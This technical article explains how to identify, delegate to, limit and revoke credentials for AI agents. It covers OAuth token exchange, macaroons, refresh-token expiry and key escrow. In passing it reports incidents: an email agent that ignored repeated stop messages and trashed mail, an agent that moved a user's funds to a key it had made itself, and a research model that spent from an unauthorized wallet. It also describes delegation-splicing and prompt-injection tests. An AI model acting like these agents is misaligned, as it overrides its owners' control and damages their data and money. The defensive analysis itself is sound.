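On a personal laptop, an agent may have no separate identity to attest. People often run agents under their own user account, so the operating system treats the agent's commands as the user's. NIST suggests running such agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access to the rest of the computer. Giving the agent a separate system account would also help, since the computer's logs could then distinguish the agent's actions from the user's.

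### Exchanging one token for another

Once the agent has an identity, the authorization server can put it in a token next to the owner's. Suppose the owner has approved read access to the calendar and a broker holds the resulting access token. Each morning, the broker sends the authorization server a token exchange request with four main parts:

- the subject token, which represents the owner (here, the access token from the original grant)
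- the actor token, which represents the agent (here, its workload credential)
- the audience, which is the service that should accept the new token
- the scope, which is what the agent wants to do there.

The authorization server checks both tokens, applies its own policy and issues a new token. Many access tokens are JSON Web Tokens, which contain a set of labelled statements called claims and a signature that reveals any alteration. Decoded, the agent's new token might look like this, with names shortened for readability:

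```
{
  "iss": "authorization-server",
  "sub": "calendar-owner",
  "act": { "sub": "calendar-agent" },
  "aud": "calendar-service",
  "scope": "events.read",
  "exp": 1796627700
}
```

The subject (`sub`) is the calendar's owner, and the actor (`act`) is the agent making the call. The audience (`aud`) is the calendar service, and other services should refuse the token. The expiry (`exp`), given in seconds since the start of 1970, is 07:15 UTC on December 7, 2026. If a meeting disappears, anyone reading the log can now see that the calendar agent acted for the owner, provided the calendar service records both names.

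A request with no actor token produces an impersonation token. Even when the request includes an actor token, Jones and colleagues let the authorization server decide whether to issue a token that names both parties. The calendar's owner may therefore find that the provider doesn't offer such tokens.

The exchange also leaves the original token valid. If the agent makes the exchange itself, it holds both tokens and can keep using the broader one. If the broker makes the exchange instead, the agent gets only the new token, or just the results of the call.

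### Adding a sub-agent

Agents increasingly hand parts of a job to other agents. Suppose the calendar agent starts a summary agent, which reads the events and writes the morning list. The summary agent needs its own identity and its own token. The software running it presents the calendar agent's token as the subject token and the summary agent's workload credential as the actor token. The authorization server returns this:

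```
{
  "iss": "authorization-server",
  "sub": "calendar-owner",
  "act": {
    "sub": "summary-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "calendar-agent" }
  },
  "aud": "calendar-service",
  "scope": "events.read",
  "exp": 1796627400
}
```

The outermost actor in the chain is the summary agent, which is acting now, and nested inside it is the calendar agent, which acted before it. The owner is still the subject. This token expires five minutes before the calendar agent's, though RFC 8693 doesn't require that. Rules for narrowing a sub-agent's rights also have to come from elsewhere.

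The inner names record earlier actors in the chain, and services must not use them to decide whether to allow a call. If the owner suspends the calendar agent, a calendar service that follows the standard therefore cannot refuse the summary agent's token on the ground that a suspended agent appears further down the chain. The authorization server has to cancel that token separately or let it expire. Jones and colleagues mention that it may be desirable to revoke exchanged tokens when the original is revoked, but they leave this to each implementation.

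The history can also be false. Sweeney describes an attack called delegation chain splicing, disclosed on the OAuth working group's mailing list in February 2026. For example, a dispatcher program that handles jobs for a whole company might hold a token representing the calendar's owner from one job and the payroll agent's credential from another. If an attacker takes over the dispatcher and submits the two together, the authorization server may issue a correctly signed token in which the payroll agent acts for the calendar's owner, even though the owner never agreed to that. The signature proves that the server issued the token, but an investigator would need other evidence that the delegation took place.

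RFC 8693 provides a partial defence through an optional claim called `may_act`, which names a party entitled to act for the subject. If the owner's token names only the calendar agent, a server that checks the claim would reject the payroll agent. Sweeney goes further by having a central server sign a receipt for every step, naming the old token, the new token and both agents. A draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, proposes six formats for carrying a delegation chain through several exchanges. The formats differ in whether anybody can verify the chain and in how much of it they reveal, since a company may not want an outside service to see all its internal agents.

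### Making a stolen token useless

Naming the agent in a token doesn't stop a thief from using a copy. If the token is a bearer token, the log will show the calendar agent reading the calendar when it was actually the thief. Sender-constrained tokens work only for a caller that can also prove it holds a particular private key.

One method is DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession). The agent's software generates a key pair and uses the private key to sign a short proof when it requests the token. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the matching public key into the token. The software then signs a new proof for each call to the calendar service, covering the type of request and the address. The service checks that the proof's key matches the fingerprint in the token. Someone who finds the token in an old transcript can't produce the proof, so the service rejects their call.

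Mutual TLS makes a similar check while the agent and the service set up their encrypted connection. The agent's software presents a certificate and proves that it has the private key, and the service compares the certificate with a fingerprint in the token. Kasselman and colleagues warn that this can fail when a proxy or gateway sits between the agent and the service, because the agent's connection ends at the proxy. A signed proof can pass through the proxy with the request, but an attacker who intercepts the token and the proof may be able to repeat the request unless the service rejects proofs it has already seen.

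Both methods would help most with the sort of leak that hit Cursor. Tokens in its old session records would have been useless unless the records also contained their keys. The protection is much weaker if the private key is in a file next to the token, because anyone who copies the folder gets both. Special hardware can stop the key from being copied, but an attacker who controls the running agent can still make calls through it. The service also has to support the check. Ordinary API keys don't have it, so the principal has to rely on a broker or network address restrictions for those.

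### Four proposals

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design with three tokens. The first is the ordinary ID token that a user gets when signing in. The second identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits. For example, if the token shows that an agent reads only text, a medical portal could send a record containing video to a human instead. The user signs the third, a delegation token, which refers to the other two and can contain an expiry time or an address for checking revocation.

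The user's signature would be useful in a dispute, since it ties the delegation to the person and not just to a provider's database. But few people manage their own signing keys, so an app would probably sign for them, and the evidence would be only as reliable as that app. The researchers also consider verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that a service can check without depending on a single identity provider, but they acknowledge that renewal and revocation would take extra work.

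South's October 2025 white paper is more of a survey. It finds that existing OAuth methods work well when one organisation controls both the agents and the services and the user is present. They work less well when agents operate across organisations, keep running after the user has left, or serve several people with different permissions, as an agent in a group chat does. The paper recommends managing agents much like employees, with a formal process for removing them. An experimental extension to SCIM, a standard that companies use to create and delete staff accounts automatically, would give each agent a record with its own owners and group memberships.

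Kasselman and colleagues mostly assemble existing standards and leave the details of delegation to OAuth. Sweeney's July 2026 draft tries to supply more of those details. It centers on a delegation server, a credential broker that also issues tokens to agents, tracks sub-agents and records the user's consent. The agent presents a DPoP-protected token to this server, which makes the call with the real credential. The tokens last at most an hour, and Sweeney recommends 15 minutes. A competing draft would let agents use delegated refresh tokens when the user is offline, whereas Sweeney keeps refresh tokens in the server's vault.

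Sweeney says this design eliminates credential theft as a way to attack the agent. The vault remains a target, though. Most services also don't support these new tokens, so the delegation server calls them with the user's stored token. The calendar service then records a call from the delegation server, and only the delegation server's log identifies the agent. Anyone investigating a deleted meeting would need both logs.

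The proposals also disagree about how long an agent's identity should last. Kasselman and colleagues give each agent exactly one identifier that stays the same for the life of that identity. Sweeney recommends a new key pair for each session and derives the agent's identifier from the key, so each session looks like a different agent. This suits programs that exist for a few minutes, but blocking one session's identifier doesn't block the next session, so the principal has to revoke the underlying consent or block the agent's operator. For an agent that runs every morning, a fixed name with a new key and session number for each session would be safer. The owner could then suspend the agent by name and still find out which session caused a problem.

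Tokens don't always name the agent in the same field. Kasselman and colleagues put the agent in the `client_id` claim, while Sweeney uses `act`. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent delegation relationships. An administrator who searches only one of the two fields for a compromised agent could miss calls that identify it in the other.

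### Where the standards stand

Anyone can submit an individual draft to the IETF, so a draft's existence is weak evidence that others support it. Of the two 2026 drafts with the broadest scope, the one by Kasselman and colleagues is further along. The IETF's working group on workload identity adopted it and by September 2026 had replaced it with its own draft. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, which can still change. Sweeney's is an individual draft in its first version and expires on January 29, 2027 unless somebody renews it.

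Drafts on agent identity and delegation turn over quickly. Sweeney counts several dozen individual drafts on one or the other. The draft that South's white paper gave as an example of naming both user and agent expired in February 2026. But the IETF's OAuth working group got a new charter in June that explicitly covers agents acting for users. A method for carrying identity from one organisation's authorization server to another's has also been approved for publication.

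According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July 28, 2026 version of MCP removes sessions, so a server no longer ties a series of requests together. A server that needs to connect one call to an earlier one gives the agent a handle, which the agent sends back as an ordinary part of its next call. The handle can end up in the transcript, so the server shouldn't accept it as proof of who is calling and needs separate proof with each request.

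The authorization part of MCP changed less, according to the security vendor Descope. Clients must now check which authorization server a response came from, which blocks attacks that trick a client into confusing two servers. The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees MCP, says organisations can manage access to MCP servers centrally, which should give administrators one place to withdraw it. MCP's authorization rules cover the connection between the agent's software and the MCP server. If that server then calls the calendar service, it needs a separate authorization, which the owner may have to revoke separately.

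NIST has not yet published guidelines. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a February concept paper from its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, asked for comments on basic questions, such as whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last for one task, and how to revoke its keys. According to the listing for Galluzzo's November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), the paper drew over 600 formal responses and the demonstration project is still in planning. In mid-November, the NCCoE had a summary of the comments on the project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" is its new term for AI), and was still inviting more.

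### Does OAuth fit agents?

In *Assembly Required*, Lombardo argues for building on OAuth. Lombardo, who works at AWS and co-wrote the draft with Kasselman, thinks the industry has an "assembly gap" rather than a lack of standards. Companies already know how to identify short-lived programs, issue them credentials and limit their access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake now let programs sign in with workload identities instead of fixed API keys. A new system would have to solve the same problems again and then persuade every calendar, bank and email provider to adopt it. It would probably repeat some old mistakes too.

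The opposing case is that OAuth assumes a known application and a person at a browser who understands what they are approving. An agent may choose its tools only after the person has left. It may create sub-agents that nobody registered, and a stranger's email can redirect it. Asking the user to approve each new step doesn't scale, because people who see too many requests start approving them without reading. Sweeney adds that standard OAuth scopes are too coarse and that RFC 8693 doesn't require a sub-agent's authority to be narrower than its parent's.

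These gaps are real, but most can be closed without abandoning OAuth. Sweeney's own protocol combines OAuth extensions. OAuth also already lets clients register on the fly, which weakens Sweeney's objection that agents can't register in advance. It is harder to establish who is responsible for a new client. Sweeney's server accepts any newly generated key, so responsibility remains unsettled until the user or an administrator approves the agent or its operator.

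OAuth with workload identity is good enough to use now for an organisation running its own agents against its own services. The objections are stronger for agents that pass work between companies. They are strongest for agents that drive a browser in the user's session, where better tokens won't help unless the website offers the agent a separate means of access.

### The register of grants

Tokens make a poor permanent record. The summary agent's token expires within minutes, and neither agent will remember it the next day. If the principal wants to know next month who had access, whoever grants the access has to record it in the register at the time. The register should include access that doesn't use OAuth, such as API keys and shared passwords, since those are the easiest to forget.

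| Field | Example for the calendar agent | Use when revoking |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The calendar's owner, with a named deputy | Shows who can decide to stop the agent |
| Agent | "calendar-agent", its software, and where it runs | Identifies what to block |
| Purpose | Send a list of the day's meetings each morning | Shows whether the access is still needed |
| Grants | Read events at the calendar service, with the issuing server, client ID, broker handle and record of consent | Lists every place to withdraw access |
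| Sub-agents | "summary-agent", which can read events | Shows what else to stop |
| Expiry | Grant ends March 31, 2027, and tokens last 15 minutes | Shows what will lapse without action |
| State | Active | Tells the issuing systems whether to supply credentials |

An agent's owner should be a person, or at least a role that somebody always fills. Enterprise Security Tech, reporting on joint guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, quotes a commentator who wants a human to sign off on what each agent can do and which systems it can access. An agent whose owner has left the company may keep its access because nobody feels entitled to remove it.

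The broker or authorization server should add grants and sub-agents to the register automatically. If the agent keeps the list in its own notes, it can lose an entry during compaction, and an attacker who controls the agent can delete one. The register should hold token identifiers or fingerprints, never the tokens themselves, so that nobody can steal tokens from it. Clicking "allow" in the agent's own window isn't enough evidence of consent. Kasselman and colleagues also require a matching grant from the authorization server, because the agent can't invent one.

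An agent's state can be registered, active, suspended or retired. A registered agent has an identity but can't get credentials for any service until it is active. Suspending an agent stops it from getting new credentials while the owner investigates, but keeps the list of its grants. Retiring it permanently removes its identity and permissions, but its record should be kept for later investigations. South warns that revoking credentials may not be enough, because the agent's registration and the trust other systems place in it may survive, and an attacker could use them to get new credentials.

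Changing an agent's entry in the register does nothing unless the systems that issue credentials check the register. With that check, software could also suspend an agent automatically when a session fails to load the agent's history. Suspending Lobstar Wilde this way would have required a broker to hold the wallet key and refuse to sign transfers until Pash had checked the balance.

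## Limiting what the credential permits and for how long

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to look through an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The same request had worked well on a small test inbox, according to posts by Yue that Willison (2026) reproduces. The real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which dropped the instruction, and the agent began moving mail to the trash.

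A screenshot of the chat shows Yue asking at 6:00 p.m. what the agent was doing, then telling it at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 to stop. It kept running commands. One, labelled "Nuclear option", was meant to trash everything older than February 15 that wasn't on a keep list. Yue couldn't stop the agent from a phone and had to run to the computer it was on. The "Nuclear option" command spared newer mail and the keep list, although Fortune (2026) quotes a speaker at Mobile World Congress who said the agent had deleted the entire inbox.

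Yue had already tried to make the agent more cautious by deleting every "be proactive" line she could find in its files, as she describes in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Those edits didn't change what the agent's credential allowed.

The agent was using gog, a command-line tool for Google accounts. The January version asked for full access to the mailbox by default, including permanent deletion, but it also had a read-only option (*gogcli*, 2026). Google offers an intermediate permission, `gmail.modify`, which allows everything except deleting mail without going through the trash. This permission would not have helped Yue, because it is sufficient for moving messages to the trash (Google, *Method: users.messages.trash*). If the agent had held a read-only token, Google would have rejected every command to trash a message, whatever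 the agent remembered. The agent could still have read the mail and made its suggestions.

A read-only token protects the mailbox only if the agent has no other way in, such as a browser where the owner is signed in. The agent can't add rights to the token, but it could leave out a restriction set in commands it writes itself, such as the read-only switch for individual gog commands that OpenClaw had documented by September.

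### What a limit can restrict

An operation limit sets what the agent may do, such as read, send or delete. Newer versions of gog can request permission only to send mail, or only to read and send it.

A resource limit sets which resources the agent may act on. Gmail's read-only permission covers the whole mailbox, so an agent sorting newsletters can also open password-reset emails. Google Drive has a narrower permission that lets an app write only to files it has created or opened.

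An audience limit ties the credential to one service, as in the token exchange example.

A time limit ends the permission at a set moment, even if everyone has forgotten about it.

A use limit allows a set number of calls, which suits a job like "delete these 40 messages". An ordinary token can't count its own uses, so the service or broker has to keep the count across sessions and update it before each action. Updating it afterwards could let two calls that arrive together both use the last remaining permission. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), describes a system called Bounded Agents that tracks an agent's history and budgets. The system's guarantees assume that it decides on requests one at a time.

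A spending cap limits money instead of calls. It should cover the total as well as each payment, because an agent can split a large purchase into small ones. The service also has to reject payments above the cap. The Codex user's monthly limit evidently didn't stop the charges in time.

Human approval makes an action wait until a person confirms it. Yue had asked for this, but the requirement existed only in the conversation. A broker can enforce it by holding the call. Each approval should cover one exact action, so that an agent can't get permission to archive a newsletter and use it to trash something else. Zhou and Zhang describe a design, SUDP, in which the user approves a standardized description of the operation and a custodian holding the credentials carries out only the operation that matches.

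### Rewriting a broad grant

The default gog grant for Gmail includes this scope:

```
scope = https://mail.google.com/
```

A short label like this can't express much. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), define a more detailed form in which the client sends a list of objects describing the access it wants. Yue's request might look like this at an invented mail service that supports the standard:

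```
"authorization_details": [
  {
    "type": "https://mail.example/access",
    "locations": ["https://mail.example/api"],
    "identifier": "inbox",
    "datatypes": ["messages"],
    "actions": ["read"]
  },
  {
    "type": "https://mail.example/access",
    "locations": ["https://mail.example/api"],
    "datatypes": ["drafts"],
    "actions": ["read", "write"]
  }
]
```

The agent can read messages in the inbox and save its suggestions as a draft. The request's `type` field determines which rules the authorization server applies to the other fields, `locations` sets the audience, and `identifier` names the resource. The server shows the request to the owner, who can approve all or part of it. The server then passes the approved details to the mail service, which enforces them.

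The request uses two objects because each action listed in an object applies to every resource listed in it. If a single object listed `messages` and `drafts` with `read` and `write`, the agent could also write to messages, which at some services might include deleting them.

The standard has no common field for a use count or a spending cap, so each service has to define its own. In its main example, a client asks to pay €123.50 to a named merchant, and the sample response contains a refresh token and an access token that lasts an hour. The request does not specify that the payment may happen only once, so the payment service has to keep track of whether it has already been made.

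A client can also ask for an access token with fewer rights than the owner approved. Lodderstedt and colleagues note that this leaves the owner's original approval unchanged. An agent that also holds the refresh token can therefore ask for the rest later.

### Restrictions that a holder can add but not remove

Token exchange doesn't guarantee that a sub-agent gets narrower rights. One solution is the macaroon, a type of token that Birgisson, Politz and colleagues introduced for cloud services in *Macaroons* (2014). Any holder can add restrictions, called caveats, to a macaroon without contacting the service that issued it, and later holders can't remove them.

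Macaroons rely on a function called HMAC, which turns a key and a message into a short code. Anyone with the key can reproduce the code, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the key. Suppose a mail service has a secret key K and issues a macaroon for a mailbox. Adding two caveats works like this:

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "token 8841")          whole mailbox, any operation
s1 = HMAC(s0, "folder = inbox")      inbox only, any operation
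s2 = HMAC(s1, "operation = read")    inbox only, reading only
```

1. The owner's broker receives the original macaroon with the code s0. It adds the inbox caveat, using s0 as the key to compute s1, and gives the mail agent the new macaroon without s0.
2. The mail agent adds the read-only caveat, computes s2, and gives the result to a sub-agent without s1.

When the sub-agent makes a call, the mail service recomputes the chain from K and checks that it ends in s2. It then checks that the request satisfies every caveat. If the sub-agent deletes the line "operation = read", it needs s1 to make the macaroon valid again, and it can't get s1 from s2. Adding "operation = delete" wouldn't help, because no request can satisfy both caveats. Time limits work the same way. When macaroons carry OAuth restrictions, the earliest expiry applies, according to slides by Madden (2024).

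The mail agent still has s1, so it can delete messages. A principal who wants a read-only agent has to add the caveat before handing over the macaroon. Asking the agent to restrict itself achieves little, because the agent would keep the broader macaroon.

A caveat can also require fresh proof from another service. For example, the mail service might accept a deletion request only with proof from an approval service, and that proof could expire within seconds.

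Macaroons are still bearer tokens, so a thief can use a copy within its caveats. Verifying a macaroon requires K, and anyone with K can forge new ones, so in the standard design only the issuing service can verify them. Birgisson and colleagues outline a public-key version that avoids this restriction. Madden cites the lack of a formal standard as a reason not to use macaroons. Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, a system for agents that combines macaroons with automatic selection of permissions based on the meaning of the task. The cryptography stops later agents from widening those permissions, but doesn't help if the first selection was too broad.

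### Estimating the exposure

A simple formula gives an upper limit on how much money a misused credential can cost:

```
loss ≤ min(C, r × T)
```

C is the cap on total spending, r is the fastest rate at which money can leave, and T is the time from the first misuse until access ends. Unless the credential expires first, T includes the time someone needs to notice the problem, decide to act and make the revocation take effect.

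Suppose an agent buys supplies from a shop that limits it to $200 an hour. All the figures here are invented.

| Credential | Cap | Time until access ends | Rate × time | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour token without renewal | None | 1 hour | $200 | $200 |
| 30-day key, and nobody notices | None | 720 hours | $144,000 | $144,000 |
| 30-day key, revoked after two days | None | 48 hours | $9,600 | $9,600 |
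| 30-day key with a total cap | $500 | 720 hours | $144,000 | $500 |
| One-hour token with a refresh token, under a 30-day grant | None | 720 hours | $144,000 | $144,000 |

At full speed, the capped key reaches its limit after two and a half hours, and the agent then can't make legitimate purchases either. A monthly cap is weaker than a total one, because a reset halfway through the 30 days doubles the possible loss to $1,000.

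The rate has to be the highest possible, not the agent's usual rate of spending. If a single call can take everything, a time limit hardly helps. Lobstar Wilde gave away its tokens in one transfer, and the PocketOS agent deleted a database in nine seconds. Yue's messages to the agent span about three minutes, so even a one-hour credential could have outlasted the episode. Limits on operations or totals matter most for fast, irreversible actions, while short lifetimes do more against a stolen credential that somebody would otherwise use for weeks.

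The formula also leaves out the harm done when someone copies private mail and the harm an attacker can do with another password found in the mailbox.

### How a refresh token defeats a short expiry

The arrangement in the last row of the table is common. Shopify's *Offline access tokens now support expiry and refresh* describes one example, in which an app can get an access token that lasts 60 minutes and a refresh token it can use to get a new access token without involving the merchant. Someone who steals only the access token can use it for at most an hour, but someone who can use the refresh token keeps access until that token or the underlying permission ends.

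Keeping the refresh token in a broker doesn't help against a misbehaving agent, because the broker keeps renewing the agent's access every hour until someone stops it.

OAuth sets no maximum lifetime for refresh tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration* (Watson, 2026), a May 2026 draft for the OAuth working group, distinguishes between how long a client can leave a refresh token unused and how long the owner's permission lasts. If these limits are seven days and ten days, a client that renews on day 7 gets only three more days, because the permission ends on day 10. A client that waits until day 8 for its first renewal is too late.

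An inactivity limit alone never stops an agent that runs daily, like the calendar agent. A limit on the credential's total lifetime ends access however often the agent runs. Watson's draft would have servers tell clients about both limits, but it doesn't require servers to set either.

Spotify's refresh tokens now expire six months after the user's original authorization, and using a token doesn't extend that period (*Introducing refresh token expiration*, 2026). The rule has covered new apps since June 18 and existing apps since July 20. Six months is still a long time for an agent doing a one-week job. The client can't tell from the token when Spotify issued it, so the client has to store the authorization date. For a memoryless agent, that date belongs in the register of grants.

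Expiry is also annoying, and people work around it. The January version of gog advertised "authenticate once, use indefinitely". By June, the instructions in *gog* had a section on avoiding the seven-day expiry that Google can apply to refresh tokens for apps still in testing. Publishing a personal app to avoid the expiry is reasonable for someone whose daily report keeps breaking, but it removes a limit that would otherwise cut off a forgotten agent within a week.

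### Ending a permission when its purpose ends

A fixed expiry requires the principal to guess how long a job will take. PORTICO, a June 2026 system for coding agents, instead withdraws a permission when the part of the job that needed it is finished. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes how PORTICO sits between the model and its tools and follows a written contract. The contract lists what the agent can use from the start, what it can request later and which events end each permission.

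In the paper's main example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to a program, which means changing two files:

1. The agent starts with access to the first file, its test file and the command that runs the tests.
2. The agent asks for access to the second file. The contract allows this, so PORTICO issues temporary handles for reading and editing it.
3. The agent makes its changes and the tests pass.
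4. PORTICO cancels the handles. The second file's name is still in the conversation, but calls using the old handles now fail.

The agent can't prolong a permission by claiming to still be working. PORTICO ignores the model's statements about its progress and relies on events such as a person's approval or the result of a test that PORTICO itself launched.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that gave the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed the task in all 10 runs. When the agent then tried to read the file again, PORTICO rejected all 10 attempts and the comparison system allowed them all. In six further cases, a model received a hostile instruction to reuse an old permission to write files, alter a code repository or contact an outside server. PORTICO blocked all six actions, and the comparison system allowed them all.

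These tests are small, and the contrast largely follows from their design, because a system that never withdraws permissions will accept old ones. They show that PORTICO's withdrawal works but do not measure how often agents misuse leftover permissions. The study also repeated the same scenarios, and Santos-Grueiro warns against treating repeats as independent samples. Most runs used a fairly small model, Qwen3-Coder 30B. In a main test on 14 tasks in real software projects, every setup, including one with full access, finished without a forbidden action.

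PORTICO's guarantees rest on several assumptions:

- Every call goes through PORTICO, and nobody has compromised the computer underneath.
- PORTICO correctly identifies what each call will touch, which can be difficult with complicated shell commands.
- The contract is right. If it gives the agent too much, PORTICO will enforce the mistake.
- PORTICO handles requests one at a time, or checks the handle again just before the action takes effect.

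PORTICO cancels its own handles, not the credentials that outside services accept.

### What tight limits cost

Withdrawing permissions blocks some legitimate work. Santos-Grueiro found that PORTICO completed 161 of 185 runs in the main set of tasks that required extra access, compared with 180 when the agent had a fixed list of allowed tools. About 8% of the fixed-list runs went outside the task's permitted scope, while none of PORTICO's did. When the agent couldn't request anything beyond its starting permissions, its success rate fell to 21%. In additional tests on real projects, PORTICO completed 31 of 42 runs, while a version that never withdrew permissions completed all 42. Some contracts ended a permission too early or offered no way to renew it, and sometimes the model didn't request it again.

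Such failures happen partly because it is hard to predict what an agent will need. Zhou and Zhang note that an agent's plan is often incomplete when the user grants authority, and that different routes to the same result can need different permissions. For example, an agent needs permission to disclose records if it sends them to an outside service, but not if it processes them on the user's computer. According to South, authorizing a flexible agent in advance conflicts with least privilege, the principle of giving only the access a job requires.

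One response is to wait for a plan and then choose permissions to fit it, as the MiniScope system does. This works less well if the agent has to change its plan halfway through, and if a hostile email has already influenced the plan, the permissions might suit the attacker. Another response is to let the agent ask for what it lacks. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes a standard way for services to tell a refused client which authorization details were insufficient, so that the client could request the missing access instead of the whole mailbox. Someone still has to judge the request, and a memoryless agent may run into the same refusal every morning unless its software records the answer.

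More requests also make people more likely to approve without reading, and South expects users to face thousands of requests as agents multiply. Janus, a system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, applies the user's standing rules first and passes only the remaining calls to an assistant that can consult the user. That should reduce interruptions, but a standing rule that is too permissive will keep allowing calls it shouldn't, without the user being consulted.

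For a job like Yue's, most of the approvals are unnecessary. The agent can review the inbox with a read-only token and list the messages to delete. The owner approves the list once, and a broker holding a separate `gmail.modify` token moves only those messages to the trash, within an hour and only once. Google's permissions can't restrict a token to particular messages, so the broker has to enforce the list. An owner probably won't read a list of 3,000 messages in full, but mail in the trash can normally be restored for a while.

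## Preparing a way back to accounts and keys that only the agent controls

The limits described so far apply when the principal controls the account behind the credential, but sometimes only the agent does. Suppose a principal asks an agent to set up a website. The agent opens a hosting account with a password it made up, encrypts the nightly backups with a key it generated, and creates a cryptocurrency wallet to pay the bills. If the only copies of these secrets are in the agent's context window, they disappear when the session ends.

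### What disappears with the session

The hosting account is the easiest to get back because the hosting company can send a reset link to the email address on file. If that address belongs to the owner, recovery takes a few minutes. If the agent registered with a mailbox it had also created, nobody can open the link, and the owner has to prove to the company's support staff that the account is theirs, using invoices or identity documents.

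The backups are a bigger problem because the hosting company never had the key. Resetting the account gives the owner access to the files but no way to read them. A user of Antigravity, Google's program for coding agents, described a similar loss in the forum post *Encrypted chats permanently bricked after PC crash*. Four conversations would no longer open after the crash, though their encrypted files were still there. Notes saved as plain text survived. The user blamed encryption keys that had existed only in the running program. That fits the symptoms, but damaged files could cause much the same ones.

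Nobody can reset the wallet. The money stays on the public ledger, where the owner can see it but can't move it.

An agent may control a key that the owner doesn't know exists. *The $2 Lost in "Shadow Custody"* (Cobo, 2026) describes a user who told an agent to buy $2 worth of tokens on the betting site Polymarket. The agent wrongly concluded that the user's wallet couldn't produce the signature Polymarket required, so it generated a new private key, moved the $2 to that key's address and bought the tokens from there. The purchase showed as successful, but the user's balance showed zero, and the user learned what had happened only by asking where the money was. This is a single case, reported by a company that sells wallets, but the new key existed only in the agent's temporary memory, so a crash would have made the loss permanent. A broker that allows transfers only to listed addresses would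 have blocked the transfer to the new address.

An owner can also lose access to a key that still exists. Nunes (2026), in *Why Agent Wallets Keep Losing Money*, describes putting $5 into a wallet made with Awal, Coinbase's command-line wallet for agents. Two days later, the team signed in again through a different email flow, and Awal created a second, empty wallet without telling them. Awal had no command to list wallets or export a key. The team spent five hours on the recovery, wrote a program to search the app's local files, and got back in by signing in with the original email. Nunes says there was no user error, but the different sign-in did set off the problem. In effect, the email account was the wallet's only backup, so the owner of such a wallet should record which address it depends on.

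### Spare copies and escrow

When the agent opens an account, the owner should register their own recovery email and phone number, become a second administrator, and keep the provider's one-time recovery codes where the agent can't read them. Like a break-glass account, these recovery routes have to work when normal sign-in fails.

The usual preparation for encrypted data is key escrow, which means leaving a copy of the key with somebody who will release it only under agreed conditions. The website agent's software could encrypt each backup with a random key, then encrypt two copies of that key, one for the agent and one with the owner's public key. The owner keeps the matching private key offline. Either party can then open the backup, and the agent can't leak the owner's private key because it never had it.

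Escrow suits decryption keys better than signing keys. Losing a decryption key means losing the data. If the agent loses a key it uses to sign in to a service, the service will usually accept a new one from the account's owner, so an escrowed copy mostly gives its holder a way to impersonate the agent. A wallet key is the exception, because no service can register a replacement.

Most wallets for people offer a seed phrase, a list of words from which software can regenerate the keys. Anyone who reads the phrase controls the wallet. On June 26, 2026, an internal OpenAI research model was updating a crypto trading app and needed tokens to pay fees on Sepolia, a test version of Ethereum. When it couldn't get free ones, it used a wallet without permission (Grigera Naón, 2026, *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*). *OpenAI Research Model Used Public Seed Phrase To Spend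 From Unauthorized Wallet* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the model got in with a public seed phrase. The tokens had little real value, but an agent that finds the seed phrase of a wallet holding real money in a notes file could spend from it the same way.

### Splitting a secret into shares

A single copy of a secret is easy to lose, but each extra copy gives a thief another place to find it. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) describes a way to split a secret into several shares so that a set number of them can rebuild it, while any smaller number reveals nothing about it. The simplest version works because it takes two points to determine a straight line.

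Suppose the secret is 42 and the owner wants any two of three shares to rebuild it. All the arithmetic is modulo 97, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 97. The owner's software picks a random slope, here 15, and calculates three points on a line:

```
f(x) = 42 + 15x  (mod 97)

f(1) = 57     f(2) = 72     f(3) = 87
```

The three holders get one value each. The secret is the line's value at x = 0, and nobody gets that point. To find it, the first two holders use the fact that the line changes by the same amount at every step:

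```
f(0) = f(1) − (f(2) − f(1)) = 2×57 − 72 = 42
```

The other pairs work too, with different multipliers. The second and third holders, for example, calculate 3×72 − 2×87 = 42.

Suppose a thief steals only the first share, 57. If the secret is 42, the slope must be 15. If the secret is 80, the slope must be 74, because 80 + 74 = 154, which leaves 57 after subtracting 97. Each of the 97 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the software picked the slope at random, so all 97 remain equally likely. A faster computer wouldn't help the thief narrow them down. The thief could try all 97 numbers, but a typical wallet key has up to 78 digits, and the same method works with a larger prime.

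If the scheme needs three shares instead of two, the software uses a curve with an x² term, and each further share adds another power of x.

The method does not detect a wrong share. If the second holder misreads 72 as 73, the calculation gives 41, which looks as plausible as the correct secret. For a wallet, the holders can catch the mistake by checking whether the rebuilt key produces the right address.

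Requiring every share is risky, as the International Association for Cryptologic Research found in 2025. It had divided the key material for its online election among three trustees and required all of them, so that no two could collude. One trustee, Moti Yung, lost a key, and nobody could decrypt the result. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) reports that the association annulled the election and decided to require two of three trustees for the rerun. That protects against another lost key but lets two trustees collude. A three-of-five rule would have protected against both a lost key and collusion by two trustees, but it would have required two more trustees.

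### Refreshing the shares

A patient thief might steal one share this year and another next year. Shamir pointed out that the owner can prevent this by replacing the shares without changing the secret. *Hash function based secret sharing scheme designs* (2011) credits a method for doing this to Herzberg, Jarecki, Krawczyk and the same Moti Yung. The trick is to add a line that equals zero at x = 0, such as 20x:

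| Holder | Old share | Added | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
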